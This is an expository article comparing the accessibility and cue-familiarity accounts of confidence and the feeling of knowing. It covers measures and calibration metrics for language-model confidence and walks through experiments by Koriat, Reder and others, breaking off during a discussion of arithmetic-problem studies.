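# When model confidence follows the amount retrieved rather than correctness

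## What confidence is and how it is measured

In the study of memory, confidence is a person's judgement of how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers who work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use the word for any score that plays the same role for a model's answer. Judgements about what is in one's own memory are called metamemory, and psychologists have long disputed what these judgements are based on. One candidate is the strength of the memory. *Tulving’s (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* lists others, including how fluently the question reads, how fluently the answer arrives and how much the person knows about the topic in general. On the accessibility view, confidence rises with how much a question brings to mind and how easily, whether or not any of it is correct.

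The same doubt arises about a language model, which may sound sure because it is right or because it retrieved a lot. Usually a model that retrieves a lot is also right. If its training text mentioned a famous novelist many thousands of times, it can retrieve a lot about her, and most of it will be true. We can distinguish the two explanations only when the material is plentiful but wrong, or scarce but right. Finding such cases requires measuring the model's confidence, checking its answer and estimating how much material it had to draw on.

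### Before the answer and after it

A feeling of knowing is a judgement, made without having the answer confirmed, that one knows the answer or would recognise it. For example, someone who cannot recall the capital of Bhutan may still feel certain of picking it out of a list. Someone who has just said "Thimphu" and is 90% sure of it is instead judging an answer already given. *Emotional Meta-Memories*, a review of the field, credits this distinction to the psychologists Nelson and Narens, who called the first kind of monitoring prospective and the second retrospective. A person making the second kind of judgement has more evidence available, because they can inspect their answer as well as the question and any fragments it brought to mind.

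Several model measures resemble the feeling of knowing. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to produce a number they called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, put a yes/no question to the model about whether it can answer, and compute

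$$J(q) = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid q)}{P(\text{yes} \mid q) + P(\text{no} \mid q)}$$

where $q$ is the question and the two probabilities are those the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They call it an illusion when the model judges that it can answer and then gets the answer wrong, and an omission when it judges that it cannot although its answer would have been right.

The feeling of knowing in models is only loosely similar to the one in people. In the usual human experiment, a person tries and fails to recall an answer, rates their feeling of knowing, and then takes a recognition test. A model typically gets only the question, and researchers check its score against the answer it then produces. Fu and colleagues therefore describe a "functional" feeling of knowing and say they do not test the human process.

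One model can make both judgements about the same question. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) first asks for a percentage chance of solving a problem and tells the model not to attempt it yet. Kale then has it solve the problem, shows the model its answer, and asks for a percentage again. Kale calls the second figure a "judgement of learning", but psychologists use that term for a prediction that one will later remember studied material, so "confidence in an answer" is safer.

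The two kinds of judgement also have different targets. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose a model gets a question right on 70 per cent of runs. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that the ideal confidence for the question is then 0.7, while the ideal confidence for any single answer is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A feeling of knowing is closer to confidence for the question.

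### Five ways to get a number

**Answer probability.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but that product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers average instead. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, take the ordinary mean. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean:

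$$c = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{T} P(g_i \mid \text{text before } g_i) \right)^{1/T}$$

with $g_1, \dots, g_T$ the tokens of the answer. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36, the geometric mean 0.60 and the ordinary mean 0.65. Strictly, all three describe a string of words in a context. "Washington" and "George Washington" compete for probability although they name the same man, and Kim and Kang stress that an identical answer scores differently after a bare question than after a prompt that asks for a guess and a probability. Answer probability resembles confidence in an answer given, though nothing in the calculation requires the model to assess that answer once it is complete.

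**The probability of "true".** Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt with two options, (A) True and (B) False. The model's confidence, which they call P(True), is the probability it assigns to (A). Because this is the probability of a single token, it is measured the same way for long and short answers. In one variant, the prompt also lists other answers the model has given to the same question, for comparison. Of the five measures, this is the closest to a person checking whether an answer is right, although models usually have no explicit way of telling whether they or someone else wrote the answer.

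**Stated confidence** is the confidence a model reports in words or numbers. The model can be asked for it along with the answer, as in Kim and Kang's prompt, which requests a best guess and the probability that it is correct. It can also be asked afterwards. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model sees its full response again and rates its confidence in it from 0 to 100. A rating given before any answer, as in Kale's first step, is called a feeling of knowing. Hedges such as "probably" have to be converted into numbers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had speakers of seven languages mark the lowest and highest confidence each phrase conveyed, then fitted a probability distribution to those ranges because people differ over what a hedge means. Stated confidence works with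 any model that accepts a prompt, whereas answer probability and P(True) require token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. But stated confidence is itself generated text, so anything that affects the rest of the model's output can also affect it.

**Sample agreement** measures confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers match. If seven of ten runs answer "Thimphu", the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Researchers must decide which answers count as the same, and a refinement called semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The score can be treated as confidence in the most common answer or as a property of the question, which is closer to a feeling of knowing. The method requires several generations per question, and a model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs still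 scores 1.0.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, to predict whether the answer is or will be correct. Its output resembles a feeling of knowing when it is read at the last word of the question, and confidence in the answer when it is read after the answer. To train a classifier called P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from the model for each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the opposite label, so that the classifier learned the proportion of correct answers. They adjusted the whole model along with the classifier, so P(IK) is more than a probe in the narrow sense. Because researchers supply the correctness labels, a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about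 correctness, but not whether the model's stated confidence draws on that information.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is well calibrated if it matches the proportion of answers that are correct, so that $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$. For example, 70 per cent of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 are correct. It discriminates well if correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, make the same distinction for human subjects, calling the general tendency to be overconfident or underconfident "bias" and the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones "sensitivity".

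The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took over from earlier work. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares, bin by bin, the share that are right with the average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. An error of zero is perfect. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width by default, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. The same data can give different errors under the two schemes.

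For discrimination, take every possible pair made of one right and one wrong answer. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, $D$ the number in which the wrong one has, and $T$ the number of ties. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{C + T/2}{C + D + T}, \qquad \text{gamma} = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Gamma, the rank correlation psychologists use most often to study metamemory, runs from −1 to 1, with random confidence expected to give 0. When there are no ties, gamma equals twice the AUROC minus one.

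Gamma and AUROC no longer match when pairs are tied, because gamma leaves ties out. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) gives the example of an invented person with 30 right and 20 wrong answers, whose confidence falls into ten bins. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 600 pairs. Confidence is higher for the right answer in 554 pairs, lower in 28 and tied in 18. Gamma is 0.904, but the AUROC of 0.938 would translate into a gamma of only 0.877. With the same answers in two bins instead of ten, gamma rises to 0.932, though the person is no better at telling right from wrong. Fleming and Lau also object that gamma shifts with a person's overall readiness to be confident. They consider AUROC better in this respect but warn that it still depends on task difficulty, so comparisons between easy and difficult tests need care.

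A ten-question example shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. Suppose three models each answer six of the ten correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The second varies its confidence, but in a way unrelated to correctness. The third, like a hypothetical subject described by Fleming and Lau, is poorly calibrated but discriminates well, giving 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one.

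| Model | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | all 0.6 | all 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | undefined |
| Scattered | three at 0.7, three at 0.5 | two at 0.7, two at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overconfident | all 0.9 | all 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |

The flat model has zero calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which four answers to throw away. All 24 of its pairs are ties, so gamma is undefined (zero divided by zero). *CALIBER* (2026) warns more generally that a model that always reports its average accuracy can look well calibrated without indicating which answers are likely to be wrong. The overconfident model has by far the worst calibration error of the three, yet anyone who learned to distrust the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence would catch every mistake.

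Some researchers also use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. Here the flat model scores 0.24 and the overconfident one 0.26, so the flat model does slightly better even though its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

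Discrimination is more informative than calibration about what confidence follows. If a model gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8, rescaling those scores to 1 and 0 fixes its calibration. But if it scores a wrong answer above a right one, no rescaling that keeps the order of the scores can correct that.

### Popularity as a stand-in for training data

Testing whether confidence follows the amount retrieved also requires an estimate of how much information a model has available to retrieve. The natural measure would be how often each person, place or work appeared in its training text, but most developers do not release that text. Researchers therefore use popularity as a proxy, assuming that what is well known on the public web was also common in training.

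The proxies come mostly from Wikipedia and include page views and the number of language editions that have an article on the entity. Ni and colleagues take the number of editions from the "sitelinks" in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. For a link between two entities, they count the Wikipedia documents that mention both. For a question about who directed a film, this gives separate figures for the fame of the film, the fame of the director the model names, and the number of documents that mention the two together. Separating them is useful because a question about a famous film is familiar whatever the model knows about its director.

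Wikipedia page views measure how often people look a subject up, and the number of language editions reflects how widely editors thought it worth an article. Neither measures how much training text covers the subject. A singer with a devoted following on forums may appear in far more training text than her short Wikipedia entry suggests. Developers also filter their data and repeat some sources more than others, so public fame may not match exposure in training, and outsiders cannot correct for the difference. Even a count of documents is limited, because two names may appear together a thousand times without one sentence stating the fact needed to answer a question. Popularity is therefore safer evidence for large differences in exposure, such as between a head of state and a village councillor, than for small ones.

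## The accessibility view: confidence follows how much comes to mind

Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposed that people cannot directly inspect the accuracy of what they retrieve and instead judge it by how much comes to mind and how easily. Koriat called the two together accessibility. For example, someone trying to name the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, may think of Sydney, its opera house and a map in a school atlas, all of which feel like knowledge.

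The amount, or volume, includes anything the search turns up, such as a first letter, a similar-sounding name or a memory of having once been told the answer. Facts about related topics also count, so people may feel that they know the capital of Sweden because they can recall the capital of Denmark. Koriat's main example of the material's intensity is how easily it comes to mind. Intensity also covers how vivid and detailed the material is and whether it keeps coming back.

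A person uses these by-products of the search to predict whether the answer will come to mind later. In Koriat's words, "If nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow." Earlier researchers had often assumed that memory has a monitor that detects a stored answer even when the person cannot retrieve it. Without such a monitor, a search that goes wrong also makes the feeling of knowing inaccurate.

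Koriat allows that people with enough time may reason about what they have retrieved, and that an implausible fragment can lower their confidence. For some questions, they can do little but reason. Hardly anyone has a gut feeling about how old Dwight Eisenhower was when he died, for example, but people can still estimate their chances of picking the right age from a list. The accessibility account applies best to quick judgements and to material that gives people nothing to reason about.

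### Why the judgement is usually right

People predict fairly well which answers they will later recognise. Koriat argues that they can do this without being able to tell whether what they retrieve is correct, because most of what comes to mind is correct. Someone who never learned the capital of Burkina Faso normally thinks of no city rather than a wrong one. People recalling a list of words report far more right words than wrong ones, even when experimenters urge them to report every word they can remember.

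Suppose a person says "I know it" whenever any answer comes to mind, and "I don't know it" otherwise. On a hard test of 100 questions, an answer comes to mind for 20, and 18 of those answers are right. Koriat distinguishes output-bound accuracy, the share of given answers that are right (here 90 per cent), from input-bound accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly (here 18 per cent). The person's rule works well whenever output-bound accuracy is high, however hard the test is. If 18 of the 20 answers were wrong, 90 per cent of the person's claims to know the answer would be wrong.

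### The letter-string experiment

Earlier experiments could not test this idea because they counted only correct fragments. Blake (1973) had people memorise strings of three letters and then report three letters every time, guessing if necessary, so the number reported never varied. When they got no letters right, they expected to recognise the string 32 per cent of the time, and when they got two right, 73 per cent. Koriat also objected that explaining confidence by the number of correct letters assumes people can tell which letters are correct, which is the ability that needs explaining.

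In his own first experiment, 30 students memorised 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, one at a time. They saw each string for one second, spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words as a distraction, and then reported as many of the letters as they could remember, in any order. They could report any number of letters, including none, which is called free report. Each right letter earned a point, but a single wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, which discouraged guessing. Whatever they had reported, the students then rated their chance of picking the string out of a list of eight, on a scale from 0 to 100, before taking that recognition test.

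| Letters reported | Students with such reports | Mean judgement | Strings recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 21 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 26 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| 4 | 30 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

The judgement rises with every letter, but recognition mostly rises too, so these averages would also fit students whose judgements follow what they actually know. To separate the two explanations, Koriat compared reports with the same number of right letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the judgement was higher for the report with more wrong letters. Recognition was lower for that report in 15 comparisons, higher in four and tied in one. Extra wrong letters therefore tended to raise the students' confidence that they would recognise a string, even though they were less likely to recognise it.

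Koriat also correlated the averages for each kind of report, holding one type of letter constant at a time. The judgement correlated positively with both right letters (.83) and wrong letters (.76), while recognition correlated .61 with right letters and −.52 with wrong ones.

This comparison must hold the number of right letters constant. In the raw averages, judgements fell from 68.1 for reports with no wrong letters to 39.4 for reports with three, because a report with three wrong letters has room for only one right one. The two reports with four wrong letters broke this pattern, with a mean judgement of 90. In both cases the student had reproduced the previous string exactly, so the letters were complete and familiar but belonged to the wrong trial.

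### The algebra of right and wrong letters

If wrong letters raise confidence and lower recognition, it may seem odd that the total number of letters predicts recognition at all. The reason lies in how the two kinds of letter vary. Let $C$ be the number of correct letters in a report, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $T = C + W$ the total. For each student, Koriat calculated how much these numbers varied from string to string. The average variance was 1.08 for correct letters and 0.33 for wrong ones, and the average correlation between them was −.51. Their covariance is then roughly

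$$\text{Cov}(C,W) = -0.51 \times \sqrt{1.08 \times 0.33} \approx -0.30$$

and the variance of the total is

$$\text{Var}(T) = 1.08 + 0.33 - 2 \times 0.30 \approx 0.80$$

The correlation of the total with each part follows:

$$r(T,C) = \frac{1.08 - 0.30}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 1.08}} \approx .83, \qquad r(T,W) = \frac{0.33 - 0.30}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.33}} \approx .05$$

This calculation uses unrounded intermediate values. Koriat reports correlations of .83 and .00. The small discrepancy is unsurprising because he averaged each student's own correlations, whereas this calculation starts from averages.

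The two terms in the numerator of the second formula almost cancel. A wrong letter adds one to the total, but students also recall fewer right letters for the strings on which they give wrong ones, so the total hardly changes. A student who judges by the total is in effect judging by the number of right letters, even though the student can't tell which letters are right.

Part of the negative correlation arises because a string has only four places. But errors also tend to occur when memory for a string is weak. Of the wrong letters, 57 per cent had appeared in the previous string, against 25 per cent expected by chance, and students recognised strings less often when their errors came from the previous string.

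Nothing guarantees this favourable balance. If we swap the two variances, so that wrong letters vary more than right ones, the correlations swap too, and the total correlates .83 with wrong letters and only .05 with right ones. A person who still judges by the total will then be most confident when most of the material is wrong.

Koriat also tested whether the students knew anything about their memory that an outsider could not infer from the number of letters. He predicted recognition from the count alone, treating three or more letters as a "yes". This was right for 72 per cent of strings, against 61 per cent for the students' own judgements split at each student's median. The comparison favours the count, because a median split turns about half the judgements into a "no" however many strings the student later recognises. Correlations with recognition over the full range are fairer, and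 they were practically equal, at .33 for the letter count and .34 for the judgement.

### Two further experiments from 1993

In a second experiment, 24 students memorised five-letter strings. Wrong letters again raised the judgement, in 20 of 22 comparisons. Their effect on recognition was much weaker than in the first experiment, with a correlation of −.03 once Koriat held the right letters constant. The average judgement fell from 58.6 after four letters to 49.8 after five, although the students recognised 89.8 per cent of the strings for which they had reported five letters. This drop is an exception to the rule that more letters bring more confidence, but it may have occurred because different students contributed to the two averages.

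The third experiment tested partial recall of meaning instead of letters. Another 24 students learned Hebrew translations of 48 invented words, which Koriat presented as Somali. When students could not recall a translation, they could say whether it meant something good or something bad, or abstain. The mean judgement was 50.1 when they got this right, 47.3 when they got it wrong and 34.9 when they abstained. Judgements were clearly higher when students had an impression of the word, but whether that impression was right made no reliable difference. In this experiment, however, the judgements hardly predicted recognition. Students recognised 60.6 per cent of the words they had given higher judgements and 57.3 per cent of the rest. The experiment therefore supports Koriat's account of what confidence is based on, but not his explanation of why it is accurate.

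### Questions that mislead most people

Nonsense strings have two weaknesses as a test. Students who have just reported three letters may feel committed to a high rating, regardless of what they think. Students also remembered the strings too well to be misled often, as 89 per cent of the letters they reported were correct. To avoid both problems, Koriat (1995) used general-knowledge questions in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, deliberately including some that often prompt a wrong answer.

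Thirty-six students tried to answer 95 questions, each with a one-word answer. Whether or not they came up with an answer, they rated their chance of picking the right one from four options, and they later took a four-option test. For this study, Koriat defined a question's accessibility as the percentage of students who gave any answer to it, right or wrong, and its output-bound accuracy as the percentage of those answers that were right.

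These two scores can differ greatly. Six students gave an original surname for Bob Dylan, and all six said Zimmerman, so the question had an accessibility of 17 per cent and an output-bound accuracy of 100 per cent. Fourteen students named a first Roman emperor, but none said Augustus, so that question had an accessibility of 39 per cent and an output-bound accuracy of zero. Comparing confidence on questions like these helps show whether it follows the amount retrieved or correctness, because the question that drew more answers drew only wrong ones.

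Koriat first varied accessibility while keeping accuracy nearly the same. He picked two sets of 37 questions with output-bound accuracy of 54.4 and 53.8 per cent, but accessibility of 25.4 and 64.5 per cent. Students gave higher judgements on the more accessible set, whether or not they had produced an answer. They did not do reliably better on the recognition test in either case.

The comparison for students who gave no answer is more informative, because they had reported nothing that could commit them to a high rating. Koriat could predict their confidence from how many other students gave an answer. He interprets this to mean that when a question brings an answer to mind for many people, it also brings more fragments of information to mind for the rest.

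He then divided the questions by output-bound accuracy. He called 52 questions consensually correct because most of the answers given were right, and 37 consensually wrong because most were wrong. He left out the six that fell at exactly 50 per cent. Across all 95 questions, students' judgements predicted recognition fairly well, with an average gamma of .49. The average was .69 on the consensually correct questions but −.05 on the consensually wrong ones, where students could not tell which answers they would recognise. On the consensually wrong questions for which they felt surest, their judgements averaged 94.3 per cent, but they picked the right answer 30.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25.

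Koriat had expected a clearly negative correlation on these questions. He suggested that the few people who know the answer to a question that most others get wrong may know it in unusual detail. Someone who has lived in Canberra, for example, has good reason to be confident that it is the capital of Australia. If such details take time to recall, faster judgements should be more misleading.

### Faster judgements

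In the second 1995 experiment, Koriat therefore gave 30 new students five seconds to judge each question and told them not to search for the answer. They rated their chance of choosing correctly between two options, on a scale from 50 to 100. He kept the 37 consensually wrong questions and matched them with 37 consensually correct ones of similar accessibility. He also added 36 questions that hardly anyone had tried to answer in a pretest. The results below leave out the 6.6 per cent of trials on which an answer came to mind within the five seconds.

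| Type of question | Accessibility (%) | Output-bound accuracy (%) | Mean judgement | Chose the right option (%) | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct | 41.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 73.3 | .31 |
| Consensually wrong | 39.7 | 18.5 | 76.4 | 43.9 | −.18 |
| Low accessibility | very low | not calculated | 58.7 | 45.1 | .02 |

The students were equally confident on the two matched sets, although they chose the right option far more often on one than on the other. They did about equally badly on the consensually wrong and low-accessibility questions, but their confidence differed by almost 18 points between the two. Gamma was now negative for the consensually wrong questions, and 24 of the 30 students individually showed the same reversal.

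The negative gamma depends partly on how Koriat built the recognition test. For the two matched sets, he took the wrong option from the most frequent wrong answers in the first experiment, so students often saw the error that the question tends to prompt. A random wrong option would probably have misled fewer of them. The mean judgements don't have this problem, because students made them before seeing any options.

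The students also took no account of whether the material was consistent. In the first experiment, some of the consensually wrong questions had drawn at most three different wrong answers, while others had drawn four to nine. The judgements averaged 77.5 for questions with few different wrong answers and 78.4 for those with many, though confidence should be lower for the latter if people weigh up competing candidates. Koriat concludes that early judgements reflect how much comes to mind but not whether the pieces agree.

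All of this assumes that the number of people who answer a question reflects how much comes to mind for someone who cannot answer it. Koriat checked this with 18 more students, who had 30 seconds per question to write down any clues they could find, such as letters, syllables or similar-sounding words. When they failed to recall an answer, they wrote down an average of 0.38 clues on each of the two matched sets and 0.17 on the low-accessibility questions. These counts support the assumption, but they are very small, and students gave higher judgements on the more accessible questions even when they had written down no clues. They may have had fragments that they could not put into words, or their confidence may have come from something else these questions have in common, such as better-known names in the wording.

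### Why right answers still earn more confidence

The main objection to the accessibility view comes from Koriat's own data. In the first 1995 experiment, the mean judgement was 59.1 when students gave no answer, 84.2 when they gave a wrong one and 94.8 when they gave a right one. The account predicts the rise from no answer to a wrong answer. But if people had no information about correctness, their judgements should have been the same for right and wrong answers. Instead, they differed by more than ten points, and the difference was highly reliable. The letter strings show a similar gap. When students reported four letters, their judgements averaged 88.6 if all four were right and 82.0 if some were wrong.

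Koriat replies that right answers come to mind more easily. In the five-letter experiment, he timed how long students took to begin their reports. Among reports of the same length, the more accurate ones generally started sooner. Faster reports also came with higher judgements than slower ones (43.1 against 38.8) when he held the number of letters constant. A student could therefore favour correct material without recognising it as correct, by trusting whatever came quickly.

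Koriat had no response times for the general-knowledge questions, so he argued indirectly. Students with plenty of time produced similar numbers of answers to the two matched sets. With only five seconds, they answered 12.3 per cent of the consensually correct questions and 7.2 per cent of the consensually wrong ones, so the right answers probably came to mind sooner. Among these fast answers, the confidence gap between right answers (99.1) and wrong ones (98.0) almost disappeared. This fits the idea that confidence depends on speed, although scores so close to 100 leave little room for a gap.

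The reply is plausible but incomplete. The decisive test would compare right and wrong answers that came to mind equally fast, which Koriat did not do. He also accepts that people may sometimes have judged the content. The data rule out the strongest version of his claim, that correctness makes no difference to confidence. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which correctness affects confidence through how easily an answer comes to mind and, when people have time to think, through reasoning about content.

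Thomas, Bulevich and Dubois (2012), in *An analysis of the determinants of the feeling of knowing*, examined when the correctness of retrieved details affects that feeling. In their first experiment, 46 students saw 60 pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word of each pair when given the first. When they failed, they could say what colour the missing word had been and whether it belonged to the same category as its partner, as "lemon" does with "kiwi". They then rated their chance of recognising it. In all three experiments, the number of details retrieved affected the feeling of knowing more than their correctness did. But when students could retrieve details of meaning, correct ones also raised the feeling of knowing.

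Nonsense strings could not have shown this, since they have no meaning to retrieve. Koriat's invented Somali words could have, but whether the good-or-bad impression was correct made no reliable difference. Thomas and colleagues cite their own earlier study, in which younger adults gave higher judgements after a correct impression of this kind. The evidence on meaning is therefore mixed, whereas the effect of the amount retrieved appears in all of these experiments.

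### From the feeling of knowing to confidence in an answer

How easily an answer comes to mind also seems to affect people's confidence in it after they have given it. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (1993), Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers before asking them general-knowledge questions. Seeing the answers beforehand made them come to mind faster and raised people's confidence in them, whether they were right or wrong.

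Koriat's evidence is correlational. People who retrieved more letters were more confident, but some third factor could have produced both. Kelley and Lindsay addressed this by changing how easily an answer came to mind without changing whether it was true, and people were more confident in answers that came to mind more easily.

Koriat had found a similar reversal for answers already given. In a 1976 study, English speakers guessed the meaning of words from unrelated languages and rated how sure they were. Greater confidence went with right answers for words that most people guessed correctly, but with wrong answers for words that most people got wrong. Koriat later explained this pattern with a separate model based on self-consistency.

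Ease of retrieval can also mislead people about what they will remember later. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), in *The Mismeasure of Memory*, ran three experiments in which the items that people retrieved most easily at first were known to be the ones they would retrieve less well later. People's predictions still followed the initial ease, so they were badly wrong. Benjamin and colleagues stress that what comes easily now very often comes easily later too, which is also Koriat's defence of relying on accessibility.

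The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes work by Pansky and Goldsmith in which people answered 30 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each choice. Their confidence seemed to depend on how easily an answer came compared with their answers to earlier questions. An answer that takes three seconds may therefore feel easier after a run of hard questions than after a run of simple ones.

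### When amount and ease point in opposite directions

Koriat's idea of accessibility includes both how much comes to mind and how easily it comes, and the two rose together in his experiments. Students who reported a single letter took 5.6 seconds on average to begin, while those who reported all five took 1.8 seconds. When the two rise together, it hardly matters which one people rely on. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, designed a task that separates them.

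Half of a group of 40 students had to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then rate their own assertiveness. In a pretest, most people had found eight or nine examples easily but struggled to get beyond ten, so students asked for twelve retrieved more evidence of being assertive, but with more difficulty. They rated themselves as less assertive (5.2 on a ten-point scale) than students asked for six (6.3), the opposite of what we would expect if people judged by the volume of evidence. Among the other half of the group, who described unassertive behaviour, those asked for twelve examples rated themselves as more assertive (6.2) than those asked for six (5.2).

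This first result was statistically marginal, but a second experiment with 158 students confirmed it. Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether students asked for twelve examples had ended with weak ones, which would explain their lower ratings without ease playing a role. Independent judges rated the last two examples in a sample of the lists, and those from the longer lists were, if anything, clearer. In a third experiment, the researchers gave students another explanation for how easy or hard the task felt, which eliminated the effect of ease, according to the abstract of *Ease of retrieval as information*. People apparently use the feeling of ease only when they think it is informative about themselves. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) note that people can reach opposite conclusions depending on which source of information they use.

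Later research has also found the effect, but in a reduced form. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 582 effect sizes from 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results could shrink it by up to a third. Reported feelings of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must contribute. People who search for twelve examples of assertiveness may also come across more counterexamples, in which case part of the effect would come from the content they recall.

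These experiments concern judgements about oneself. Schwarz and colleagues also required their students to reach a fixed number, whereas Koriat's stopped when nothing more came to mind. A quota of twelve makes people notice a shortage they might have missed if they had been free to stop at eight. The amount retrieved may therefore predict confidence well when people retrieve freely, but poorly when they are forced to continue.

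Koriat's account does not specify how much weight people give to how much comes to mind and how much to how easily it comes. If a large amount of material comes slowly, the account is compatible with high confidence, because there is a lot of it, and with low confidence, because retrieving it took effort. The account makes a definite prediction only when amount and ease imply the same level of confidence, or when a researcher measures them separately and decides in advance which should matter more.

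## The familiarity view: confidence follows how well known the question's terms are

In Koriat's account, people judge whether they know an answer by what they retrieve, so they have to search memory first. Yet people can often say whether they know an answer before they have had time to find it. The psychologist Lynne Reder showed this in 1987 by asking people to decide, like game-show contestants, whether they could answer a general-knowledge question. *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009) notes that people decided much faster than they could begin to answer.

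Reder proposed that the first feeling of knowing comes from the question. If its terms are familiar, the answer is probably in memory and worth searching for. If they are unfamiliar, it makes more sense to work the answer out or give up. Psychologists call this cue familiarity, where the "cue" is the words that prompt the search.

The usual test of this view is priming, which makes a question's terms more familiar without teaching the answer. Reder had people judge how common certain words were, then used some of those words in general-knowledge questions. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) report in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* that the earlier exposure raised people's initial feeling of knowing but not their chance of recalling or recognising the answer.

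*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) found the same effect in people who had already tried and failed to recall an answer. People learned pairs of words, either reading the second word or generating it themselves. For half the pairs, they also rated how pleasant the first word was. Only rating the first word raised the feeling of knowing, and only generating the second word improved recall. The result was less clear with general-knowledge questions, where priming the answer raised the feeling of knowing too.

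### Problems that people saw but did not solve

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic because experimenters can control how often people see a new problem. Participants saw problems such as 23 × 27, many of them repeatedly, and had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. Those who chose to retrieve had 1.4 seconds to start their answer, while those who chose to calculate had 20 seconds. Some later problems combined familiar numbers with a different operator, so someone who had practised 23 × 27 might now see 23 + 27. Participants had never solved these problems, but they were just as likely to think they knew the answers as for the originals.

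Retrieval could also explain this result. Someone who mistakes 23 + 27 for the practised problem may begin to retrieve the old answer, and the part they retrieve could produce the feeling of knowing. Confidence would then follow retrieved material, as Koriat claims, even though the material is wrong.

To test this explanation, Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, made some problems familiar while giving people little chance to learn the answers. They analysed data from 20 participants, who each completed 252 trials, a quarter of them with problems from a special set. Participants chose between retrieving and calculating on every trial, but on five of every seven showings of a special problem, the screen went blank after this choice and they moved on without answering. A correct answer from memory earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5, so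 participants had reason to choose retrieval whenever it was likely to work.

The quick choices were good ones. Participants took less than 650 milliseconds on average, and gamma between choosing retrieval and retrieving successfully was .82 for multiplication and .87 for an operator that the researchers had invented. For the special problems, Schunn and colleagues then estimated how the choice depended on past exposure:

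$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \dots + 0.128\,E - 0.281\,A$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing retrieval, $E$ is the number of times the participant had seen the problem and made the choice, and $A$ is the number of times they had gone on to attempt an answer. The dots stand for differences between participants and time spent studying the answer. Each additional exposure multiplied the odds of choosing retrieval by $e^{0.128}$, or about 1.14. If a feeling of knowing depended on the start of an answer coming to mind, practice at answering should have raised the odds further. Instead, each attempt multiplied them by about 0.76. This decrease is surprising under either theory, and it is based on few attempts, at most eight per problem.

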